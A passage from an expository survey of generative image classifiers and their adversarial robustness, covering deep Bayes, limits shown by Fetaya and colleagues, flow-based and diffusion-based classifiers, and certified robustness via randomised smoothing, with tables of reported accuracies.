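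In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was only 54% without any attack. Astuteness can't exceed accuracy, so the model could reach at most 54% under attack, and only if no attack changed a correct label. The network of Mądry and colleagues had already achieved 46% accuracy under L-infinity attacks on the same dataset.

A decoder that can draw more varied pictures can make the classifier worse. With as many latent numbers as pixels, each class's decoder could in principle draw any image, so every class would contain a perfect match for every input and the distances would no longer separate the classes. A milder version of this problem occurs when the decoder for cats can also draw a passable dog, which reduces d_c for photographs of dogs and therefore the robustness radius. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a thesis from the University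 of California, Berkeley, calls such images out-of-domain reconstructions. By limiting them and making other changes, it extended robust generative classifiers from simple digits to structured colour images.

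## Why did generative classifiers lose their robustness on natural images?

Schott and colleagues showed with ABS that a generative classifier could withstand fairly large L2 perturbations of handwritten digits, but the first generative classifiers for photographs were either inaccurate or easy to fool with an attack designed for them. Most of the detail in a photograph has nothing to do with its class. A generative model has to describe all of it, so the label hardly affects the model's training loss.

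### Deep Bayes

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built a faster relative of ABS called deep Bayes, which also uses variational autoencoders. They compared seven ways to write the joint distribution of an image x, its latent vector z and the label y. Four of them are generative:

- GFY: p(y) p(z | y) p(x | z, y)
- GFZ: p(z) p(y | z) p(x | z, y)
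- GBY: p(y) p(z | y) p(x | z)
- GBZ: p(z) p(y | z) p(x | z)

ABS has the structure of GFY. In GFY and GFZ, the decoder receives both the latent vector and the label. In GBY and GBZ, it receives only the latent vector, which must therefore contain all the information about the class. The other three structures, DFX, DFZ and DBX, are discriminative because they predict the label directly from the image, the latent vector or both.

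To classify an image, deep Bayes estimates p(x, y) for each label. The encoder q(z | x, y) proposes K latent vectors, ten by default, and the model computes

p(x, y) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ | x, y).

Dividing by q corrects for the encoder sampling some vectors more often than others, a technique called importance sampling. The estimate approaches the true p(x, y) as K grows, whereas the ELBO stays below it unless the encoder is perfect. Ten draws per class also take far less computation than the search in ABS. But drawing them requires the encoder, which ABS avoids because attackers can fool it.

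Deep Bayes can also refuse to answer, using any of three rules:

- The marginal rule rejects an image if −log p(x) is too high, meaning that the image is improbable whatever its label.
- The logit rule rejects an image if −log p(x, y) is too high for the predicted label y.
- The divergence rule compares the predicted label probabilities with their average over training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if the two are too different.

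Li and colleagues set each threshold so that it would reject 5% of normal training images. The logit rule is the most specific to generative classifiers. If an attacker gets a picture of a cat classified as "dog", a perfect model would assign the picture a very low probability given that label, and the rule would reject it.

All the models were over 98% accurate on MNIST. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, GFZ and GFY were less than 50% accurate, so Li and colleagues used only the aeroplanes and frogs. The generative models labelled 89% to 92% of these correctly, compared with 97% for a Bayesian neural network. The next table shows accuracy under two L-infinity attacks. The momentum attack resembles projected gradient descent but also uses the directions of earlier steps.

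| Model | MNIST, size 0.2, projected gradient descent | MNIST, size 0.2, momentum | Aeroplane / frog, size 0.1, projected gradient descent | Aeroplane / frog, size 0.1, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFY | 27% | 30% | 26% | 17% |
| GFZ | 38% | 40% | 22% | 15% |
| GBY | 36% | 23% | 26% | 15% |
| GBZ | 57% | 27% | 67% | 40% |
| DFX | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DFZ | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DBX | 18% | 29% | 1% | 1% |
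| Bayesian neural network | 12% | 7% | 1% | 1% |

The aeroplane and frog figures cover only the 1,577 of 2,000 test images that every model labelled correctly before the attack, so they overstate astuteness. The generative models still did much better than the discriminative ones on these images, and GBZ did best.

GBZ's lead was much smaller under the momentum attack. A difference this large between two similar attacks suggests that the first failed to find some adversarial examples. Li and colleagues checked for hidden gradients and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the robustness, because attacks without access to the model's gradients succeeded less often than attacks with access. This check rules out only one symptom of hidden gradients, since all the attacks could have been weak.

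The detection rules worked better on digits than on photographs. The logit rule caught 66% of successful projected gradient descent attacks on GBZ for MNIST at size 0.2, but only 17% for aeroplanes and frogs at size 0.1. Li and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the logit rule together on MNIST. The more weight the attack gave to avoiding detection, the less often it changed the label, so they concluded that an attacker could not both change the label and avoid detection. But at an intermediate weight, the attack changed the label of 29% of images and the rule caught only 22% of those cases, leaving about 22% of all images mislabelled and undetected.

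### An adaptive attack on deep Bayes

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks for thirteen published defences, including deep Bayes. They tested GBZ, the structure that had seemed most robust, and reduced its accuracy to below 5% with L-infinity perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Versions of the attack that also targeted the divergence rule succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, each adversarial example worked about 90% of the time, and every time when they fixed the model's random draws.

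The random draws were themselves a weakness. With only ten latent vectors per class, the estimates varied so much that the MNIST model mislabelled a normal test image on 5% to 10% of tries. A model that errs on 5% of tries has only a 0.6% chance of being right 100 times in a row, so someone can submit the same image repeatedly until the model mislabels it. More draws would correct this but make classification slower.

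Tramèr and colleagues also found that only one of the four terms in GBZ's score had much influence on the label. This was the output of a small network that predicts the label from the latent vector. The reconstruction error, which measures how well the model can redraw the image, varied little between classes. The structure of GBZ helps to explain this. If we carry out Bayes' rule exactly, the label probabilities are

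P(y | x) = ∫ p(y | z) p(z | x) dz.

GBZ infers which latent vectors could have produced the image, then labels them with a discriminative network. Unlike the decoders in ABS, its decoder never compares the image with what each class looks like.

The CIFAR-10 model was also vulnerable because it relied on another network's features. To classify all ten classes, Li and colleagues had replaced the pixels with features from VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, which raised the accuracy to about 90%. If an attacker can make VGG16 produce the features of another class, no model of those features can distinguish the altered image from a real member of that class. Neighbour votes in a network's feature space failed for a similar reason.

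These failures are specific to deep Bayes. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the model that distinguishes aeroplanes from frogs, and they left open whether their methods would work on ABS.

### A nearly perfect model that is easy to fool

A better generative model would avoid the problems of deep Bayes but might still not be robust. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) constructs a model that can be made arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still has undetectable adversarial examples near about half of all inputs.

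Their example uses a ball surrounded by shells. Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin is between a and b. The two classes are equally common, with distributions

p(x | 0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ),

p(x | 1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3).

Almost all inputs of class 0 are in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and almost all inputs of class 1 are in a shell much further out. A few inputs of both classes are inside the ball. Most of these belong to class 0 because λ₁ is much larger than λ₂. The Bayes classifier therefore predicts 0 in the ball and in the thin shell around it.

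The model q is exactly right about class 1. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the thin shell together:

q(x | 0) = U(0, 1 + Δ).

In many dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball is near its surface. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 19 trillion. With Δ = 0.01, the model therefore gives the inner ball only one part in 19 trillion of the probability of class 0.

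Suppose λ₁ is 0.0001 and λ₂ is 0.000001. An input in the inner ball has a 99% chance of belonging to class 0, but the model assigns this a probability of about one in 19 million, so it confidently predicts class 1. Only about one input in 20,000 falls in the ball, so this mistake barely affects the model's accuracy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is also tiny, about 0.001 in one direction and 0.00005 in the other.

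An attacker can exploit the mistake almost half of the time. Every input in the thin shell is within 0.01 of the inner ball, and moving it into the ball changes the model's prediction from 0 to 1, while the true class is still almost certainly 0. A detector that flags improbable inputs does not help, because the model's density is about 19 million times higher in the ball than in the shell.

Fetaya and colleagues prove that such an example exists for any perturbation size, any level of confidence and any positive limit on the two divergences, if the dimension is high enough. Their theorem guarantees that more than a third of inputs are vulnerable, and in their construction about half are. So a small divergence cannot guarantee robustness, because closeness on average does not imply closeness everywhere.

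Fetaya and colleagues ask whether the model or the data causes the mistake. The Bayes classifier can be robust here, because the shell of class 1 starts 0.99 beyond the thin shell. The mistake therefore comes from the model, although the high dimension puts so many inputs close to the mistake. They chose this model by hand, so the example doesn't show that training would produce it. But training would do little to prevent it, because a training set of 50,000 examples would include only two or three from the inner ball.

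### What the label is worth

Generative models usually learn by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to make the training data as probable as possible. For an image x with label y, the loss has two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits needed to store the image (the first part) and its label (the second part) using a compression scheme based on the model. Naming one of ten equally likely classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so a model that ignores the connection between image and label needs at most 3.3 bits more than a perfect one.

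A good model of CIFAR-10 needs about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image, or roughly 10,800 bits in total. Guessing evenly among the ten classes adds only 3.3 bits for the label, about 0.03% of the loss. Predicting textures and backgrounds just 0.1% better therefore reduces the loss three times as much as learning to classify perfectly. Trying to classify can also increase the loss, because a model that gives the correct label a probability of one in a thousand needs 10 bits for it, compared with 3.3 for an even guess.

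With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, likelihood training would recover the true distribution, which minimises the whole loss and gives the Bayes classifier. In practice, a model has limited capacity, and training uses nearly all of it on details that do not depend on the class.

Fetaya and colleagues measured the effect with normalising flows. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a vector of the same length. Each class has its own normal distribution over these vectors, and the likelihood of an image is

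p(x | y) = p(f(x) | y) · |det J|,

where the determinant of J, the matrix of derivatives of f, corrects for how much f stretches or shrinks space around x. Unlike a variational autoencoder, a flow gives the exact likelihood under the model, so a loose ELBO cannot cause its errors.

They trained a base model on likelihood alone and a reweighted model with far more weight on the label part of the loss. A third, split model kept the class information in a few coordinates of the vector and used the rest to describe the image.

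| Model | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per value | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the split model is 27 points more accurate than the base model, but it needs 0.06 more bits per value, or about 180 more per image. The base model therefore has the better likelihood, even though it misclassifies 43% of photographs. The same happened with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. When Fetaya and colleagues gave the label more weight, its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 85.8%, but the number of bits it needed per value also rose, from 3.05 to 3.34.

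This also undermines the logit rule of deep Bayes. A model can assign a label 99.999% probability if the image takes about 20 more bits to encode under every other label. But the total number of bits varies between images by much more than 20, so a cat image's likelihood under the label "dog" is not unusually low for a dog image. Fetaya and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of test images under the correct label and under the most likely wrong one, and the two sets of values largely overlapped.

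### Attacks on the detector

Fetaya and colleagues then tested whether a limit on −log p(x), like the marginal rule, would catch adversarial examples. Their limit accepted every normal test image on MNIST but rejected 21.4% of those on CIFAR-10.

They ran Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack and the gradient-free Boundary Attack, each once against the classifier alone and once in a version also designed to avoid detection. The table gives the results for the reweighted model, with L2 perturbations of up to 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

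| Dataset and attack | Mislabelled, classifier attacked | Mislabelled and undetected, classifier attacked | Mislabelled, both attacked | Mislabelled and undetected, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 100% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| MNIST, Boundary | 82% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 97% | 0% | 99% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

For the split model, the shares of undetected attacks differed by at most seven percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack defeated both the classifier and the detector on every image, with perturbations less than a tenth the size of those on MNIST. Testing with the gradient attack alone would have made detection appear to work. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues had similar results with the same gradient attack but did not try the Boundary Attack.

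Fetaya and colleagues describe their MNIST models as robust, but that robustness depends heavily on the detector. Without it, L2 perturbations of 1.5 fooled the reweighted model on every image, while ABS kept 80% accuracy at the same size. Even with the detector, the simpler Boundary Attack fooled the model undetected on 43% of images. The 0% in the last column therefore reflects a weakness of the modified attack, which failed on images where the simpler version had succeeded.

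### Blended photographs

The modified Boundary Attack starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original through images that the detector accepts. It can only succeed if there is such a path, so Fetaya and colleagues examined the straight line between pairs of real images from different classes:

x_α = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀, for α between 0 and 1.

The midpoint of the line between two photographs looks like a double exposure, which rarely occurs in the data, so a good generative model should assign it a low likelihood. For 1,487 pairs of MNIST digits, the likelihood fell in the middle, and the detector accepted the whole line for only 0.5% of pairs. For 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real images at either end. The detector accepted all the blends, although it rejected 21.4% of real test photographs.

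An input can have a high likelihood without looking like the data. Suppose an input is 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. Their squares add up to about 3,072 for a typical input, but only about 1,536 for the average of two inputs. The average is therefore more likely by (3,072 − 1,536)/2 = 768 natural-log units, or about 1,100 bits, even though an input like it would almost never occur. Blending two photographs also evens out contrasts and fine detail, so the result takes fewer bits to describe. A detector can guard against this by also rejecting inputs with unusually high likelihoods, which Li and colleagues had suggested but left for later work.

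Likelihood training does little to remove such regions. If a model puts half of its probability on images that never occur, every real image becomes half as likely, which raises the loss by only one bit out of about 10,800. Giving a real training image almost no probability raises the loss far more. So the model learns to cover all the data, even if it also covers much of the space in between.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

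CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset to find out which difference mattered. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. The same pixels still identify the digit, but a generative model now has to fit the background too. They also made versions with blurred backgrounds, which contain less detail.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per value |
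|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Strongly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Sharp backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but it again assigned blends of two images as high a likelihood as real ones. Detail unrelated to the class is therefore enough to cause the failure seen on CIFAR-10, even when the classes are easy to tell apart. This experiment tested blends, not attacks, so it explains the detector's failure more directly than the classifier's.

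The data contribute to these failures by making the label a tiny part of the problem, but a robust classifier is still possible, because someone who reads the digits can ignore the backgrounds. The training objective explains why a model with a better likelihood can be worse at classifying and can give high likelihoods to blends without much penalty. The unreliable encoder and the noisy estimates of deep Bayes are faults of that model. Li and colleagues also blamed their decoder, which measured errors pixel by pixel, for leaving "holes" where unnatural images had a high likelihood.

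### Changing the model

E-ABS (Ju and Wagner, 2020) keeps the separate autoencoders of ABS and the search for the best latent vector, but changes the training to discourage out-of-domain reconstructions. Ju and Wagner reported that it was more robust than either ABS or adversarial training on house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs. These images are more complex than MNIST digits but far more uniform than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a small latent vector can still describe most of the variation within a class.

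Dong, Liu and colleagues, in *API-Net* (2020), avoided the difficulty of modelling photographs almost entirely. Their method, anti-perturbation inference, searches for a small change Δ that would undo the attacker's perturbation. It runs a separate search for each label y and scores the label by

max over Δ of log p(y | x + Δ), with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 14/255 on CIFAR-10.

The probability p(y | x + Δ) comes from a single adversarially trained network. If the original image was a cat, a small Δ should be enough to restore a convincing cat, but not to produce a convincing lorry. Δ is kept small because a larger one could add features of the wrong class.

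Dong and colleagues derive this score from a model of p(x, y) and call the result a generative classifier, but the terms for the probability of the image are the same for every label and cancel out. This leaves a discriminative network with a search around the input, which doesn't learn how the images of a class are distributed. It avoids the problem of the 3.3 bits because it doesn't have to model the background.

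They tested it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with L-infinity perturbations of 8/255. The attacks in the table each took 100 steps and used different losses.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Carlini and Wagner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 82.2% | 47.3% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.8% | 52.0% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10, API-Net | 81.3% | 62.9% | 54.6% |
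| SVHN, adversarial training | 94.3% | 52.9% | 51.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.1% | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, API-Net | 87.7% | 73.7% | 60.3% |

On MNIST, with perturbations of 0.3, API-Net was less than a point better than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding the search to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under attack by about 5 points. Training the network and the search together added another 11.

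These figures may be too high. The search has no simple gradient, so Dong and colleagues had to approximate one for their attacks. For the network with ordinary adversarial training, both losses gave almost the same accuracy, but for API-Net, accuracy was 8 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 13 points lower on SVHN with the second loss than with the first. Such a large gap suggests that the attacks missed some adversarial examples.

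### Changing the training objective

A flow can also stay fully generative if the loss gives more weight to the label. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) derives such a loss from the information bottleneck, a principle for learning features that keep information about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the image. Flows trained this way were almost as accurate as standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

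Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, used the same loss for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It has the form

L = L_X + βL_Y,

where L_X measures how well the model describes images regardless of their class, and L_Y how well it separates the classes. They designed their invertible network to resemble ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, although it took about twice as much computation.

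| Model | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0, no label term | none | 2.59 |
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 |
| β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 |
| No image term | 76.3% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | none |

An ImageNet picture at this resolution has 150,528 values, and the flow with no label term needs about 390,000 bits to describe one. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits. The model with β = 1 reaches 67.3% accuracy but needs about 263,000 more bits per image than that flow, and the models with higher accuracy need far more. A generative classifier can therefore nearly match an ordinary network's accuracy on varied photographs, but when it does, it is a poor model of the images. Its label probabilities may be good on average, but it has moved away from the accurate class distributions that were supposed to make it robust.

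Mackowiak and colleagues found that the immunity to attacks reported for smaller datasets did not carry over to ImageNet. Their generative classifier did have other advantages over ResNet-50. It could detect unusual inputs and adversarial attacks with a test that rejects inputs with very low or very high likelihoods. It was also less overconfident. Among answers given with at least 99.7% confidence, about 1.2% were wrong with β = 1, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50.

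## Do diffusion models make generative classifiers robust on natural images?

Diffusion models are networks that learn to remove noise from images. They made generative classifiers accurate on photographs and, in tests by the classifiers' designers, more robust than adversarially trained networks. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) reported 75.7% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 photographs under L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, compared with 70.9% for an adversarially trained network. But their classifier adjusts each image before applying Bayes' rule, and without that adjustment its accuracy under attack was only 35.9%.

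### Scoring a label by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to images and teach a network to predict that noise. At noise level t, the noisy version of an image x is

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t ε,

where ε is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each value in the image, and α_t and σ_t set the proportions of image and noise. There may be 1,000 levels, from almost no noise to almost nothing else. The network receives x_t and t and returns its estimate of ε. Someone who starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise ends up with a new picture. A conditional model also receives a label y, so the user can ask for a cat.

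A diffusion classifier uses the same network to label an existing image. It adds noise to the image, runs the network once for each label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. At a moderate noise level, the outline of a cat is still visible but the fur is not. A network that receives the label "cat" knows roughly what the fur should look like, so it can separate noise from image better than it could with the label "lorry". The error for label y is

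e_y(x) = E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ],

where ε_θ is the network's prediction, w_t is a weight for each noise level, and the average runs over noise levels and random draws of ε. With the right weights, −e_y(x) plus a constant is an ELBO for log p(x | y). If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | x) ≈ exp(−e_y(x)) / Σ_c exp(−e_c(x)).

Suppose that a picture of a cat produces these invented errors at three noise levels:

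| Noise level | Error with "cat" | Error with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Medium | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| High | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The averages differ by 2, so the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. To change the label, an attacker has to reverse this difference, for instance by raising the average for "cat" and lowering the one for "dog" by slightly more than 1 each. This may be difficult because the same small perturbation has to work at many noise levels, and at high levels the noise masks most of it.

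The choice of weights affects how closely the method follows Bayes' rule. Developers of image generators often set every w_t to 1 because this produces better pictures, and some diffusion classifiers do the same. The score is then no longer a bound on the likelihood, and high noise levels count for more than they would in the bound. This probably favours coarse shapes over fine detail, which could make the classifier more robust while taking it further from the Bayes classifier.

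### Cost and randomness

With 1,000 noise levels and ten labels, classifying one image takes 10,000 runs of the network. Chen and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would take a million runs per image. Attacks are even slower because the attacker needs gradients through these runs at every step. Most tests of diffusion classifiers therefore use a few hundred images.

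Using fewer noise levels reduces computation, but Chen and colleagues found that it also greatly reduced accuracy under attack, even when accuracy on normal images hardly changed.

The random noise also complicates attacks. An attacker who computes a gradient with one draw of ε may find a direction that doesn't work with the next draw. Attackers usually address this with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws before each step. With too few draws, the attack can fail even though adversarial examples exist.

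This seems to affect diffusion classifiers less than other methods that use noise, because they already average over many noise levels. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly computed their classifier's gradient for the same image, the directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means identical. Averaging over five or ten draws instead of one did not make their attack stronger on a sample of 64 images.

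### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen and colleagues first derived the diffusion model with the lowest possible loss on a fixed set of images. For each label, this model compares the noisy input with all images of that class in the set and gives closer ones more weight. At low noise levels, almost all the weight falls on the nearest image, so the classifier resembles one-nearest-neighbour. At high noise levels, the classifier compares the input with an average of many images.

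This ideal classifier kept 100% accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues take this as support for the idea that accurate densities lead to robustness. But the fixed set included the test images and their labels. To be classified correctly, an attacked test image only had to stay closer to its own original than to images of other classes, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* had already found wide gaps between the classes of CIFAR-10. The result is therefore weak evidence of robustness on photographs a model has not seen.

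The trained diffusion classifier labelled 93.6% of normal test images correctly, but only 35.9% under L-infinity attacks. Its noise-prediction error on adversarial examples was much larger than the ideal model's. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the model estimates the density badly on these examples, or because the ELBO is far below the model's true likelihood.

Their remedy, likelihood maximisation, moves the input to a nearby place where the model works better. Before classifying an image x, it looks for an image x̂ that minimises the error of the diffusion model without a label,

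min over x̂ of E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x̂_t, t) − ε‖² ], with ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The search takes five gradient steps, each with one random noise level and one random draw of noise. The 8/255 limit matters because a larger change could turn the image into one of another class. The diffusion classifier then labels x̂. Chen and colleagues call this combination of search and classifier the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). Unlike API-Net, which searches separately for every label, RDC adjusts the image once without using the labels.

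To make classification faster, Chen and colleagues changed the last layer of the network so that it predicts the noise for all labels at once. This multi-head diffusion model needs one run per noise level, however many labels there are, and cut the time per image from 9.9 to 1.4 seconds. With ordinary diffusion training, it generated pictures as well as the original model and had almost the same loss, but it was only 60% accurate as a classifier because its predictions for different labels were nearly identical. Fetaya and colleagues had found the same problem in earlier likelihood models, where the label has too little effect on the loss. Training the model to classify directly raised its test accuracy to 82.5% but left it with no robustness. Finally, they trained it to copy the original model's prediction for every label.

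The comparison of RDC with other defences used 512 random test images from CIFAR-10. Most of the defences were tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks under which an image counts as robust only if every attack fails. The comparison also used StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. None of the adversarially trained networks in the table had been trained against StAdv.

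| Model | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Likelihood maximisation and an ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

As on MNIST, adversarial training gave less protection against types of perturbation that it had not covered. RDC did well against all three types. It scored 5 points higher than the L-infinity-trained network against L-infinity perturbations and 3 points lower than the L2-trained network against L2 perturbations. With 512 images, the margin of error for a result near 75% is almost 4 points, so these two differences could partly be due to chance, but the differences on perturbations not covered in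 training are far too large for that.

The StAdv results look too good, though. The diffusion classifier has exactly the same accuracy with and without this attack, so the attack apparently failed on all of the roughly 479 images it labelled correctly. A model that loses more than half its accuracy to one kind of small perturbation is unlikely to be completely immune to another, so the attack may not have worked properly on this type of model.

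Chen and colleagues also tested three older generative classifiers. One of them, by Zimmermann and colleagues, uses a model closely related to diffusion but calculates the likelihood by integration instead of using the ELBO. Its accuracy was 95.0% without an attack and 0% under each of the three attacks. If a more accurate likelihood were enough for robustness, this classifier should have been at least as robust as the diffusion classifier. Averaging over noise may therefore matter more than the accuracy of the likelihood.

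### How much to trust the 75.7%

The search inside RDC makes exact gradients hard to compute, because the attacker has to differentiate through steps that are themselves gradients. To avoid this, the main attack computed its direction as if likelihood maximisation left the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues had enough memory to check this shortcut against exact gradients only on a version of RDC with a single search step, not on the five-step version. The single-step version's accuracy was 69.5% with exact gradients and 69.9% with the shortcut, so the shortcut weakened the attack only slightly in that version.

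They also tried an attack that searches for images to which the diffusion model already assigns high likelihood, so that likelihood maximisation would not change them. RDC kept 77.5% accuracy, so this attack was weaker than the main one. In another attack, they tried to match the class scores of an image from a different class, as Tramèr and colleagues had recommended. RDC's accuracy was then 90.0%, slightly higher than without an attack, so this test added almost no evidence of robustness.

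One result suggests that randomness may explain part of the robustness. Chen and colleagues combined likelihood maximisation with an ordinary network and compared two versions of the search. Accuracy under attack was 71.7% when each step used a single random noise level, but 2.3% when each step averaged over all noise levels, which leaves less randomness. They argue that the randomness smooths out the places where adversarial examples would occur, and that they had allowed for it by averaging gradients over 100 draws. But such a large drop could also mean that the attack on the random version was too weak. RDC itself depended much less on randomness. When it ran the network separately for every label, the same change lowered its accuracy under attack from 80.1% to 73.2%.

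In smaller tests, RDC kept 53.1% accuracy on 128 CIFAR-100 images, 10 points above the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. On 256 images from nine broad ImageNet classes, with perturbations of 4/255, it kept 58.4%, less than 2 points above the best such network.

RDC's designers ran all these attacks. Deep Bayes had also passed its designers' tests before Tramèr and colleagues reduced one version's accuracy to below 5%, so an independent attack would provide much stronger evidence about RDC's robustness.

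*Struggle with Adversarial Defense? Try Diffusion* (2024) introduces the Truth Maximised Diffusion Classifier, which starts from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a public text-to-image model, and continues training it on perturbed images with their correct labels. This is a form of adversarial training, but the model still learns to predict noise and still classifies by Bayes' rule. On CIFAR-10 it reportedly kept 82.8% accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of 0.05 and 86.1% under L2 perturbations of 0.05. These figures aren't comparable with those for RDC, because the L-infinity limit is larger than 8/255 and the L2 limit is a tenth of the usual 0.5. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.05 can have an L2 size of 2.8 on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 55 times the L2 limit used here. Accuracy was only 3 points lower under the L-infinity attack, which suggests that the attack was not used to its full effect.

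### A certificate from noise

In a second paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues looked for guarantees that no future attack could overturn. Their proof uses the fact that a diffusion classifier averages its errors over random noise. Moving an image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy images around it, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For example, if the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the image moves by 0.25, the clouds share about 80% of their probability, so the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.20.

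Chen and colleagues used this to show that no label probability of the diffusion classifier can change by more than a constant L times the L2 size of the perturbation. If the correct label has probability p_A and the next most likely label has p_B, the prediction is safe for perturbations shorter than

(p_A − p_B) / (2L).

This certificate is weak because it assumes the probabilities change as fast as possible throughout. It can't guarantee a radius above 0.39 even for a completely certain classifier, and the average radius in tests was only 0.156.

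They obtained larger radii with the randomised smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, which returns the most common label among copies of the image with added noise of standard deviation σ. If the two most common labels have shares p_A and p_B, no perturbation of L2 size below

(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the answer. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. As the shares come from a sample, the calculation uses a cautious estimate of each, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong that the user sets in advance.

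A large certified radius requires a classifier that is accurate on noisy images, and the ordinary diffusion classifier only handles clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore derived an ELBO for an image that already contains noise. Their best version, which they call a noised diffusion classifier, first estimates the clean image. It then adds more noise, removes it with each label in turn, and picks the label whose results are closest to the first estimate.

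The next table gives certified accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. DensePure removes the noise with a diffusion model and then uses an ordinary classifier. Boosting smooths a group of networks instead of a single one.

| Method | L2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Boosting | 70.6% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
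| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

Chen and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth of the number in the earlier studies. Since more copies give tighter estimates, their figures might be higher with the same number. But even 10,000 copies, ten labels and 1,000 noise levels amount to 100 million runs of the network for one image. (Their own count is ten times higher.)

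Two changes reduced the computation for ImageNet pictures, which were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The first uses the same noisy image for every label, which makes the errors easier to compare because a difficult draw of noise raises all of them together. With this change, eight noise levels were enough to preserve accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second discards most of the 1,000 labels in a quick first pass. The certified accuracy was 46.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0, at least 8 points higher than the other methods in the comparison at both radii.

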